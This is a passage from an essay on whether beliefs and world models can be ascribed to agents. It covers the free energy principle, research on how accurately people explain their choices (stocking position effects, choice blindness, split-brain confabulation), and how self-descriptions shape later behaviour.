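The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce a result, but not how likely that result is. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the probabilities themselves.

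Control theorists had made similar claims before. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, which could mean doing the same thing in every state. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects another such result from control theory with the interpretation maps that Virgo and colleagues introduced.

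The world model in Richens and colleagues' theorem is more than as-if in one important way, because the observer doesn't choose what it contains. The beliefs that an observer derives from Savage's theorem need not be true, and the observer of the coin counter could choose its prior. But the robot's 0.7 is a fact about the button, and the robot could not bet well on so many different values of *r* unless that fact had somehow shaped its policy. The observer does have to know the robot's goal at each moment, so the theorem doesn't help when both goals and beliefs are unknown.

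The robot may contain the model without using it. Like Block's table of conversations, a huge table could list the right action for every goal and every history. An observer could calculate the button's success rate from the table, but the machine that looks up the entries never does. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a model exists in the policy. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent plans with the model, or support deeper claims about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

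Researchers can test whether a system uses a model by altering the part of a network that seems to represent some fact and checking whether the system then acts as if that fact had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that using this test to show that a system has a world model at all can be circular, because only a system that already has one would be expected to respond so coherently. The test is still the most direct one available for identifying which internal states guide an action.

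Their proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which no person does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds when the agent sees only part of the state and chance is involved.

The theorem gives only general support to a capable person's explanations. A man who can get to any part of a city by bus, whichever buses are running, must have learned a good deal about them. If he says he took the number 12 because the number 7 is always late, he probably does believe that the number 7 is always late, but he may have taken the number 12 out of habit rather than because of that belief.

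### Does minimising free energy involve belief?

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a theory, the free energy principle, that would apply to far more than capable agents. It concerns systems that have a boundary separating their internal states from their surroundings. Free energy, in this context, is a measure of how badly a system's supposed beliefs fit its inputs. Let *s* be an input, *y* the hidden state of the surroundings, and *q* the distribution over *y* that an observer assigns to the system's internal state. Then

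*F* = *D*[*q*(*y*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *s*)] − log *p*(*s*).

*D* measures how far *q* is from what a perfect Bayesian would believe after receiving *s*, and is zero when they agree. The other term, −log *p*(*s*), is larger for more surprising inputs. Suppose dark clouds appear on half of all mornings and rain follows them 80 per cent of the time. With logarithms to base 2, a system whose state stands for an 80 per cent chance of rain when it sees dark clouds has a free energy of 1 bit. If its state stands for a 50 per cent chance, its free energy is about 1.32 bits. Reducing free energy therefore brings a system's supposed beliefs closer to the ones it should have. A system that can act may also reduce it by seeking inputs that surprise it less.

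According to the free energy principle, systems that meet certain mathematical conditions behave as if they were minimising free energy. People disagree about whether such a system really has beliefs or whether *q*, the probability distribution that represents them, is only part of the scientist's description.

The best argument that these beliefs are real is that the scientist doesn't choose them. Virgo and colleagues could assign almost any prior to the coin counter, but in the versions of Friston's theory that they examine, the interpretation comes from the long-run statistics of the system and its surroundings. To find out what an internal state represents, one works out which inputs usually go with it, and then which external state usually goes with those inputs. The internal state then represents a bell curve centred on that external state. If this works, the beliefs are as objective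 as any other statistical fact about the system. It may still seem absurd to attribute beliefs to very simple systems, and one possible reply is Dennett's view that belief comes in degrees.

The strongest objection is that this makes beliefs too hard to get wrong. Biehl and Virgo point out that a model derived from the actual environment can't differ from that environment. But a woman may firmly believe that a coin is fair when it isn't, and any account of belief has to allow for that. A stone in a garden shows why carrying information doesn't seem to be enough for belief. Its inner temperature varies with its surface temperature, which varies with the air temperature, so we can assign to each inner temperature a bell curve over air temperatures. The stone carries information about the air, but it would be strange to say that it believes anything.

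Defenders could let the model differ from the environment. Virgo and colleagues' interpretations already allow this, and Biehl and Virgo report that a similar idea has since appeared in work closer to Friston's original theory. But that gives up the advantage of objectivity, because an observer who can choose the model will again find several that fit. The theory also assumes that the statistics of the system and its surroundings stay the same over time, which is hard to reconcile with a person who grows up and learns. The sceptics seem to be right that, under the bare principle, a description in terms of free energy shows as-if belief at most, just as a planet's path fits an equation that the planet doesn't solve.

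*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, 2026) describes programs that engineers build to store one set of probabilities for the hidden state of the world and another for the observations they prefer. Such a program uses both to calculate which course of action has the lowest expected free energy, then takes it. Wilson and colleagues argue that this meets Davidson's requirement that beliefs and desires cause the action, and that anyone can check this by inspecting each step.

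They apply this to a simulated T-shaped maze, where the agent can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. A programmer could swap the stored preferences for cheese and shock and leave everything else unchanged. If the agent then headed for the shock, the preferences would have caused the change, and the programmer would have identified them as a separate part of the mechanism. Nobody could do this with the stone, because no part of it represents a preference.

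Wilson and colleagues go further and say that such an agent is always rational given its model, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs or unusual preferences. This is true of their programs because of how they are built. It would be a poor assumption about people, since it leaves no room for simple slips like the one Stich's boy makes at the lemonade stand.

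## How accurately people explain their own actions

A programmer can replace the preferences of an active inference program. Psychologists can't do this to a person, but they can change something in her surroundings, test whether this affects what she does, and then ask her to explain her behaviour. In the best-known experiments of this kind, people overlooked what had influenced them and gave a different cause.

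### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a supposed consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everybody said no. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar position effect when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

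Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and many other experiments that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes that lead to their judgements and choices. On their account, a person explains her action by asking herself what would make somebody act that way and naming the most plausible cause that comes to mind, rather than by remembering what produced it. She learns many of her theories about causes from her culture, such as that drivers stop because the light is changing, and forms others by noticing what tends to go together in her own life. If she has no theory, she looks for a cause that resembles the effect. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

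Such explanations will often be right. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and few other causes are plausible. By this standard, the woman who took her umbrella because of the forecast is probably right. They expected errors when the cause is something people hardly notice or would never think of, such as the order in which they looked at things or somebody not smiling. People also look for causes as big as their effects. For example, insomniacs blamed stress and overlooked an overheated room.

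Norman Maier's 1931 experiment fits this account well. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked by, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. They said that it had just dawned on them. Even when he pressed them, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had shown did not help people solve the problem. All of them said that the twirled weight had helped them and the swinging cord had not. The twirled weight seemed a plausible source of the idea because the solution also involved a weight on a cord.

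People also report influences that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. More than half of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise.

### Asking people who were not there

If self-explanations come from shared theories, people who know only the outline of a situation should explain it just as well as those who were in it. Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. They varied five things: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged four of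 the applicant's qualities and said how each of the five things had affected their judgement. A second group, the observers, never saw the file and only said how such a fact would affect their opinion of somebody.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
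|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, where a good academic record is widely known to count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups were wrong in much the same way on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is not evidence that people are aware of their own mental processes unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

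These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each thing the researchers varied. Correlations such as 0.14 and −0.31 could easily be due to chance. Averages can also hide accurate reports by individuals. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant more and the other half like the applicant less, and every reader reported their own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, so they wouldn't show that every reader was right.

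In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that the sceptics had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and had used inappropriate statistical tests in several experiments. When they reanalysed the data from the job application experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their own thinking. They recommended that researchers study when people have such access instead of asking whether they have it.

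In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), John Adair and Barry Spinner objected to comparing participants with observers. They argued that similar answers from the two groups can't cleanly test what participants know about themselves. They also thought the evidence did not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what the researcher expects. Their first point is right regardless of the second. If one person knows it is raining because she can see it, and another knows because he heard the forecast, their agreement doesn't show that she relied on the forecast too.

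### What the shopper could have known

Each shopper saw the stockings in only one order. To know that position had affected her choice, she would have to know which pair she would have picked in a different order. The researchers could tell that position affected the group because they had the choices of 52 people, but they couldn't tell whether it had affected any one shopper.

Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments has the same limitation. They asked 81 students to memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the pairs raised the proportion of target answers, such as the brand Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. The students hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason. They said instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. But about half of the students who gave a target answer would probably have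 given it anyway, and for them the mother's detergent may have been the real explanation. Neither the students nor the researchers could tell which students these were. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that people in their experiments may often have been right that something else mattered more.

In 2014, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions and found it much weaker than most people supposed. They argued that the position of the stockings did not directly influence the shoppers' choices. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last one. If the pairs are identical, she will end up with the one on the right. Because she compares quality at each step, she has good grounds for saying that she chose by quality. Nisbett and Wilson had also suggested that the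 effect might come from the habit of shopping around before deciding.

This defence works for part of what the shopper says. She may know that she was looking for quality. But if she adds that the pair on the right was better quality because it had a finer knit, she is wrong, because all the pairs had the same knit.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, objects more generally that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and introspection with reasoning and with looking back. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and making up her mind, even if she is wrong about what caused her to choose one pair over another. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it is a much weaker defence of self-explanation, because someone who asks "Why did you choose that one?" usually wants to know what caused the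 choice.

### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

The stocking study shows that a group of people left something out of their explanations, but it can't show that any one person's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a conjuring trick to show that individual explanations were false. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked a participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid the pictures face down and slid the chosen one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On some trials, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph, and the participant received a picture of the other woman.

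Each of the 120 participants saw fifteen pairs of women's faces, and the experimenter swapped the faces in three of them. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, at the time. Including swaps they said in a later interview that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than those given two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

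When participants missed a swap, they usually explained the choice without difficulty. Some praised a feature that only the wrong photograph had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, so it can't have been the reason for their choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original choice, as when somebody holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had picked her because she smiled. Many reasons were too general to fit one face better than the other. Independent raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest.

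Petter Johansson told the digest of the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to say so. The same research group later had people taste jam and smell tea, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to explain their preference. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

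If ordinary explanations come from a memory of the choice, and explanations after a swap are made up on the spot, the two should sound different. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for these differences in a new experiment with 80 participants. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones, counting pauses, laughter, hedges such as "I suppose", first-person pronouns, specific nouns and many other features, including some that other researchers had used to detect lies.

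The researchers found two differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, both in a condition where the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9 per cent of the words in explanations of real choices and 7.8 per cent in explanations of swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7 and 3.7 per cent. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from the first experiment. The researchers made about fifty comparisons, and at the usual threshold of one in twenty, two or three should look significant by chance. But they also found more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so the method could detect differences where they existed.

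Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful reporting is what needs to be shown. Participants gave similar explanations whether or not the photographs had been swapped, but this doesn't settle the question. In both cases the participant looks at a photograph he believes he chose and describes what he likes about it. Relying on the picture in his hand leads him to a wrong explanation after a swap. Without a swap, he did choose that picture, and the features he points out may well be the ones that attracted him. Choice blindness shows that people can explain a choice fluently without remembering why they made it, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong when nobody has tricked them.

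### The shovel and the chicken shed

Some of the most striking false explanations come from people with a divided brain. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech. Each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives what the person sees on the opposite side of the point she is looking at. After the operation, researchers can show something to one half without the information reaching the other half.

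In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half. When they asked him to point to related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel, which would be useful for clearing snow. They asked him why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In similar tests, when the researchers showed the right half of a patient's brain an instruction to walk, the patient would get up and say he was going to fetch a drink. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does.

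These cases are good evidence because the experimenters had supplied the cause of the action. They show that a person can give a false explanation promptly and sincerely, without feeling that he is guessing. But the patient's answer was only half wrong, since he did point to the chicken because of the claw, which the speaking half of his brain had seen. He explained both choices in the same confident tone.

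What the cases show about everybody else is much less clear. Few people have had the operation, and the half of the patient's brain that answered the question had no access to information about the snow. In an intact brain, that information could reach the parts that produce speech. The patient may have had to make something up only because the surgeon had cut the connection.

### Thinking aloud

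Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed protocol analysis in the 1980s, argued that people can report what they are thinking during a task much more reliably than they can give their reasons afterwards. The researcher asks them to say their thoughts aloud but not to explain what they are doing, because explaining requires extra thought and may change how they do the task.

Suppose a man multiplies 36 by 24 in his head while thinking aloud. He says "four sixes are twenty-four, four threes are twelve", forgets to carry the two, and gets 124 instead of 144. He then adds 720. A listener can predict from what he has said so far that he will answer 844 and not 864. What he says therefore includes some of the steps from which the mistake follows, so it does more than make the mistake intelligible afterwards.

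Thinking aloud reveals only the steps people are aware of. Someone multiplying in their head can't say how they know that four sixes are twenty-four, and someone solving Maier's problem may have nothing to report until the answer appears. In 1989, Edward Russo, Eric Johnson and Debra Stephens found that when people reported their thoughts after a task, they forgot or invented a substantial amount in every task tested. They concluded that researchers should check the accuracy of such reports in each case rather than rely on a theory that says they should be accurate. Most everyday explanations are of this less reliable kind. People don't usually think aloud while picking up an umbrella, and others usually ask them why they took it only afterwards.

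### How people choose a home

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that people can report very accurately how they made a choice, even afterwards. About 300 participants each made a hundred choices between two homes to rent. A table described each pair by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them.

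To check these reports, the researchers worked out from each person's choices how much weight she had really given to each attribute. In the standard model, the value of a home is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each *w* is the weight of that attribute. Suppose a woman gives size a weight of 0.75, the kitchen a weight of 0.20 and everything else no weight. One home scores 0.6 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, so its value is 0.47. Another scores 0.5 and 0.9, so its value is about 0.56, and she chooses the second. Someone who went by size alone would choose the first. A hundred choices of this kind are enough to estimate a person's weights and to show whether she used a shortcut. One shortcut was to use a single attribute. Another was to count every relevant attribute equally, and a third was to note which home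 was better on each attribute but not by how much.

The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80. It was 0.86 when the researchers repeated the experiment with new sets of homes, and 0.57 when people chose between real films and then had to watch a trailer for one of them. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for the others were still 0.75 and 0.82 in the two experiments. People found it harder to say which method they had used. Between 35 and 47 per cent described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

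Morris and colleagues also repeated the comparison with observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and, unlike the participants, earned more money for judging that person's weights accurately. On average, the observers' correlations were still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32). Specialists also underestimated the participants' accuracy. After reading a description of the experiment with homes, 147 decision scientists and others with research training in the field predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the participants, and only three of them predicted one as high as 0.80.

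These results are stronger evidence than the job application experiment because they compare each person's report with her own choices rather than with a group average. Morris and colleagues also avoided the assumption, which had distorted earlier research, that everybody weighs all the attributes as in the standard model. Only 40 per cent of their participants did this.

But the conditions were unusually favourable. The table set out every attribute in words, the choices were repetitive, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. All nine attributes were plausible reasons for choosing a home, so Nisbett and Wilson would have expected accurate reports too. The researchers varied which home appeared first, but they didn't ask whether that had influenced anyone. Someone who accurately reports that she cares about size may still tend to pick the home on the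 right when two homes are equally good, as people did with the stockings.

The earlier account gave no reason to expect the participants' large advantage over observers. On that account, people sometimes know about their own unusual reactions, such as hating it when strangers slap them on the back, but such cases are rare. But preferences about homes and films often differ from person to person, and people seem to know a good deal about their own.

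### Interpreting oneself

In the 1960s and 1970s, Daryl Bem developed self-perception theory, one of several theories of where self-knowledge comes from. He proposed that people learn what they think and want partly by observing what they do. A woman asked whether her husband likes brown bread may answer that he must, because he is always eating it. Bem thought she might answer a question about herself in the same way. When the inner signs of an attitude are weak or unclear, she is in much the same position as an outside observer.

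An experiment by Bem and Keith McConnell in 1970 supports part of this. Students wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they were free to refuse, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When the researchers asked them what they had thought a week earlier, the students said they had held their new opinions all along. They had not noticed changing their minds, so they could hardly have observed what caused the change.

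In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers credits people with more evidence about themselves than Bem does. He argues that we interpret ourselves with the same mental faculty we use to interpret others, and that this faculty never has direct access to beliefs or decisions, but does have access to sensations, feelings, mental images and the words we say silently to ourselves. A woman looking at a list of homes may hear herself think "far too small", which no observer can hear. She still has to interpret the words, since they might express a firm judgement or a passing doubt, but she does it so fast that she doesn't notice. On this view, people explain their own actions by taking the intentional stance towards themselves, with better evidence than an outsider has.

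Other philosophers think that we know some of our mental states without interpretation. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people have a simple monitoring mechanism. If a woman believes that it will rain, the mechanism takes that belief and produces the belief that she believes it will rain, without relying on observations of her behaviour or a theory of how minds work. Nichols and Stich thought that people do need such a theory to work out what caused a belief or an action. So even if the woman knows directly that she expected rain, she may have to infer that this is why she took her umbrella.

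The results on homes and films count against the idea that people know their own choices only as outside observers do, because the observers saw the same choices and judged them less accurately. They don't show whether Carruthers or those who believe in direct access are right, since both expect people to have an advantage over observers. The advantage might come from people's theories about themselves, such as "I'm the kind of person who would hate a small home". Morris and colleagues doubt this, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. As a better test, they propose altering people's choices with subtle visual cues whose effects nobody could easily guess, and seeing whether people can report what changed. Accurate reports would be hard to explain by theory or inference.

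### Where self-explanations fail

The shopper says she chose the pair on the right for its finer knit. If that were why, she would have chosen that pair even if it had been on the left, but she probably wouldn't have. Her explanation therefore fails to predict what she would do if someone moved the pairs, or in other new cases. Bibb Latané and John Darley found a more serious example. The more people who can hear someone having what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to help. Participants insisted that the presence of others had not influenced them, however the researchers put the question. A person who says "I stayed where I was because it didn't sound serious" may be sincere, and may even be right about how it sounded to him, but he would probably have gone to help if he had been alone.

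An explanation given after a swapped photograph fails in a different way. A man who pointed to a blonde woman, but was handed a photograph of a dark-haired one, may say "I chose her because I like dark hair." This may correctly predict which of two other women he would choose, and an experimenter who varied only their hair colour might confirm it. But it can't be the reason he pointed to the blonde woman. A correct prediction also doesn't show that he already preferred dark hair when he chose, because giving a false reason can affect what people prefer later.

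People are most accurate when they report what generally matters to them. In the experiments with homes, the researchers set the attributes, so the weights they estimated show roughly how changing an attribute would change a person's choices. An accurate report of those weights therefore passes the tests of prediction and intervention. It is less informative about any single choice, and people are often wrong about how they combined the attributes.

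Hardly any of this research examines the case that interested Davidson, in which someone has two good reasons and acts on only one. Experimenters have mostly compared a plausible reason with a cause that nobody would think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings. When Nora left the party, her early train and Paul's arrival were both obvious, plausible reasons. She and Sam have the same theory about why people leave parties, but neither of them can use it to work out which reason she acted on.

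Nora has some evidence that Sam lacks, because she can remember what she was thinking and what she intended. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have this kind of private knowledge, but they warn that a vivid thought may have had no influence on what the person did. If Nora remembers ordering her taxi before Paul arrived, she has good grounds for her explanation. But if she thought of the train and saw Paul at the same moment, and left a minute later, she may not know any better than Sam which of them made her leave.

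## Self-descriptions that change the behaviour they describe

A person who describes her own behaviour can then act to make the description true, whereas an astronomer's model of a comet has no effect on the comet. Nora may know no better than Sam why she left the party. But once she has said that she leaves early when she has a train to catch, she can leave the next party early for that reason, while Sam can only wait to see whether his explanation of her behaviour holds.

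In *True Believers*, a diner has to name a dish, so he asks for something more specific than he had in mind, a two-egg mushroom omelette. Three eggs would have suited him just as well before he ordered. Once he has ordered, Dennett wrote, he acquires an interest in getting exactly that, provided he is a man of his word. His order describes his desire slightly inaccurately at first, but placing it changes the desire to match.

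McCarthy thought that Dennett had treated two desires as one. In his notes on Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1990), he distinguished the diner's rather unspecific desire for food from the new desire he has once he orders, which is for the restaurant to carry out the order as he gave it. Suppose a bowl of soup goes past and the diner realises he would have preferred it, but he eats his omelette without complaint. "I'm eating this because I wanted an omelette" would be a poor explanation, since he is eating it because he ordered it.

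In the same essay, Dennett argued that nobody can give up the intentional stance towards themselves. A doctor looking at a scan of her own brain can take the physical stance towards herself, but she can't take only that stance, because she is also trying to find something out and deciding where to look next. Dennett credited this point to the philosopher Stuart Hampshire. Even if the scan let her predict that she would order a second one, she would still have to decide whether a second scan was worth having. Anyone who deliberates must therefore treat herself as having some beliefs and aims, though she can be wrong about which ones she has.

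### Gilbert's autobiography

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) argued that when people describe themselves, they are describing the main character in an autobiography they keep telling. He compared this self to a centre of gravity, as he did beliefs. If someone asks why a lamp doesn't tip over, we can answer that its centre of gravity is low, and this competes with plainly causal answers, such as that somebody has nailed it to the table. Similarly, we make sense of a person's actions by organising them around a single character, and people make sense of their own actions in the same way.

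Dennett imagined a machine that writes novels to show that such a story needs no self to write it. The machine is not conscious, and its designers have no particular novel in mind. It prints "Call me Gilbert" and goes on to produce Gilbert's life story. Dennett then gives the machine wheels and a television camera. If somebody hits the robot with a baseball bat, a similar attack on Gilbert soon appears in the novel. If somebody locks it in a cupboard, it calls for help and sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert" to whoever lets it out. Readers can now use the novel to follow what the robot does, but Dennett still counts Gilbert as a fictional character. In *Artifactual selves* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, he said that such a fiction is an abstraction, like the Equator, and not an illusion.

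David Velleman accepts most of Dennett's account in "The Self as Narrator", an essay in his book *Self to Self*, but he thinks the self is real. He compares Dennett's autonomous person to a rabbit that seems to pull itself out of a hat when the hat is doing the trick. Velleman thinks people really are autonomous, because they act on the stories they tell about themselves.

In Dennett's example, the robot's novel about Gilbert mostly follows what the robot does. Suppose that the robot also prints "I am going to the window" before it moves, and that its designers have made it keep its movements consistent with its story. It then goes to the window partly because of what it printed, so the story helps cause the events it describes. Velleman holds that a narrator who can act to match his story, as well as report his actions, is describing himself and not an invented character.

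Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, objects that if there are no real selves to begin with, telling stories can't create them. Velleman can reply that storytelling gives an existing human being a new ability, to guide her behaviour by a description of herself, without claiming that it creates a self. Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, also wants to keep Dennett's analogy while giving the self more explanatory power, and identifies the self with dispositions that people create and describe in their stories. An experimenter can test a disposition, for example by changing "window" to "door" in the robot's memory. If the robot then went to the door, the sentence would have affected its behaviour. That would be enough to show that a self-description can help to explain behaviour, whether or not we call Gilbert real.

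### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man has butter on his list but buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down that purchase as butter, the mistake is in the record.

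The philosopher Victoria McGeer has argued since the 1990s that people's statements about their own minds often guide what they go on to do. On this regulative view, a woman who says "I intend to give up smoking" is committing herself to act as someone with that intention would, rather than reporting something she has found by examining herself. Other people can fairly complain if she doesn't act that way. She has special authority about her intentions because she can bring her behaviour into line with what she says, so she has less authority if she rarely keeps her word.

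Tadeusz Zawidzki applied a similar idea to whole societies in his book *Mindshaping* (2013). He argues that people can predict one another so well because they have made one another predictable, by imitating and teaching each other and by correcting anyone who breaks norms. If he is right, the intentional stance works on people partly because they have learned to behave as others expect, though this can't explain why it also works on clams.

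In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes avowing a belief from merely attributing it to oneself. A woman asked whether she thinks it will rain normally looks at the sky and makes up her mind, without considering any evidence about herself. But a patient in therapy may accept, on her therapist's evidence, that she believes her brother betrayed her, although she finds no betrayal when she thinks about what he did. She can't avow the belief, even though she attributes it to herself. Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Going by his record, he will probably gamble again soon. But if he treats whether he will gamble purely as a question of evidence, he has already given up his resolution.

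Commitment can make a statement about the future true. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half said they would. When somebody rang a few days later to ask them, about 31 per cent agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction. People still overestimated their willingness to help, but making a prediction had brought their behaviour much closer to it. Later attempts to raise voter turnout in this way have had mixed results.

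Velleman's comparison of memory with intention helps to show why a statement about a past cause is different. He imagines that he seems to remember looking over the battlefield of Austerlitz as Napoleon, when the image comes from a 1976 re-enactment of another battle, on Breed's Hill. He is remembering Breed's Hill, whatever he thinks, because the image came from there. When he forms an intention, however, he stores a thought for later use, and whether he carries it out depends on what he does when the time comes.

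When Nora says that she left because she had an early train, she also implies that an early train is a good enough reason to leave a party. She can treat it as one from now on. But nothing she does later can change what made her leave that night, which is what Davidson's "because" is about. As an account of that cause, her explanation is like the detective's record, and if it is wrong, she can only correct it.

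Dennett thought that people can make their past more definite when they go back over their own lives, but can't undo the parts that are already determinate. He compared them to a novelist adding to a character. If readers asked John Updike for another novel about the youth of Rabbit Angstrom, Updike would make up new facts rather than reveal ones he had kept to himself, and Rabbit would become a more definite character. Similarly, if Nora had never settled whether she was tired of parties in general or only of that group of friends, she may settle it by what she says now. But whether she would have stayed if the railway company had cancelled her train doesn't depend on how she later tells the story.

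An explanation that someone gives during an action falls somewhere in between. Suppose a woman reaches for her umbrella out of habit and says, "I'm taking this because it's going to rain." If she then checks the forecast and is ready to put the umbrella back if no rain is expected, the rain becomes her reason for taking it outside, even though it wasn't her reason for reaching for it.

### Defending an opinion one did not give

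The best evidence that a mistaken self-description can change what people later prefer comes from studies of choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues reported that people later rated the face they had wrongly accepted more favourably and were more likely to choose it. Taya and colleagues found a similar change the same year, but it had disappeared a week later.

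Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect would last longer for political opinions. They asked 140 people at Lund University in Sweden to mark on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve statements about current issues, such as whether the state should take over responsibility for schools from local councils. An experimenter then went over four answers with each participant, after the tablet had secretly moved two of them to the opposite side of the scale. All the participants read the statements aloud and said whether they agreed, and half also explained why. They could correct any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later, and again about a week after that. The researchers then repeated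 the experiment with 232 people.

The table shows how often the later ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from the participant's original answer.

| Original answer | Minutes later, first experiment | Minutes later, second experiment | A week later, first experiment | A week later, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 67% | 41% | 47% |
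| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 6% | 10% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 13% | 12% | 17% |

These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because people tended to accept alterations to opinions they were less sure of, and some of those opinions might have changed anyway. But the tablet randomly selected which answers to alter, so comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones is fair. On a 100-point scale, the altered answers had moved 12 or 13 points further towards the false position than the unaltered ones after a few minutes. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the answers that people had corrected, which hardly moved.

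Giving reasons seemed to make the effect stronger. Across both experiments, counting only the altered answers that people had accepted, those who had given reasons had moved about 30 points after a few minutes and 20 after a week. Those who had only read out their position had moved about 20 points after a few minutes and 10 after a week.

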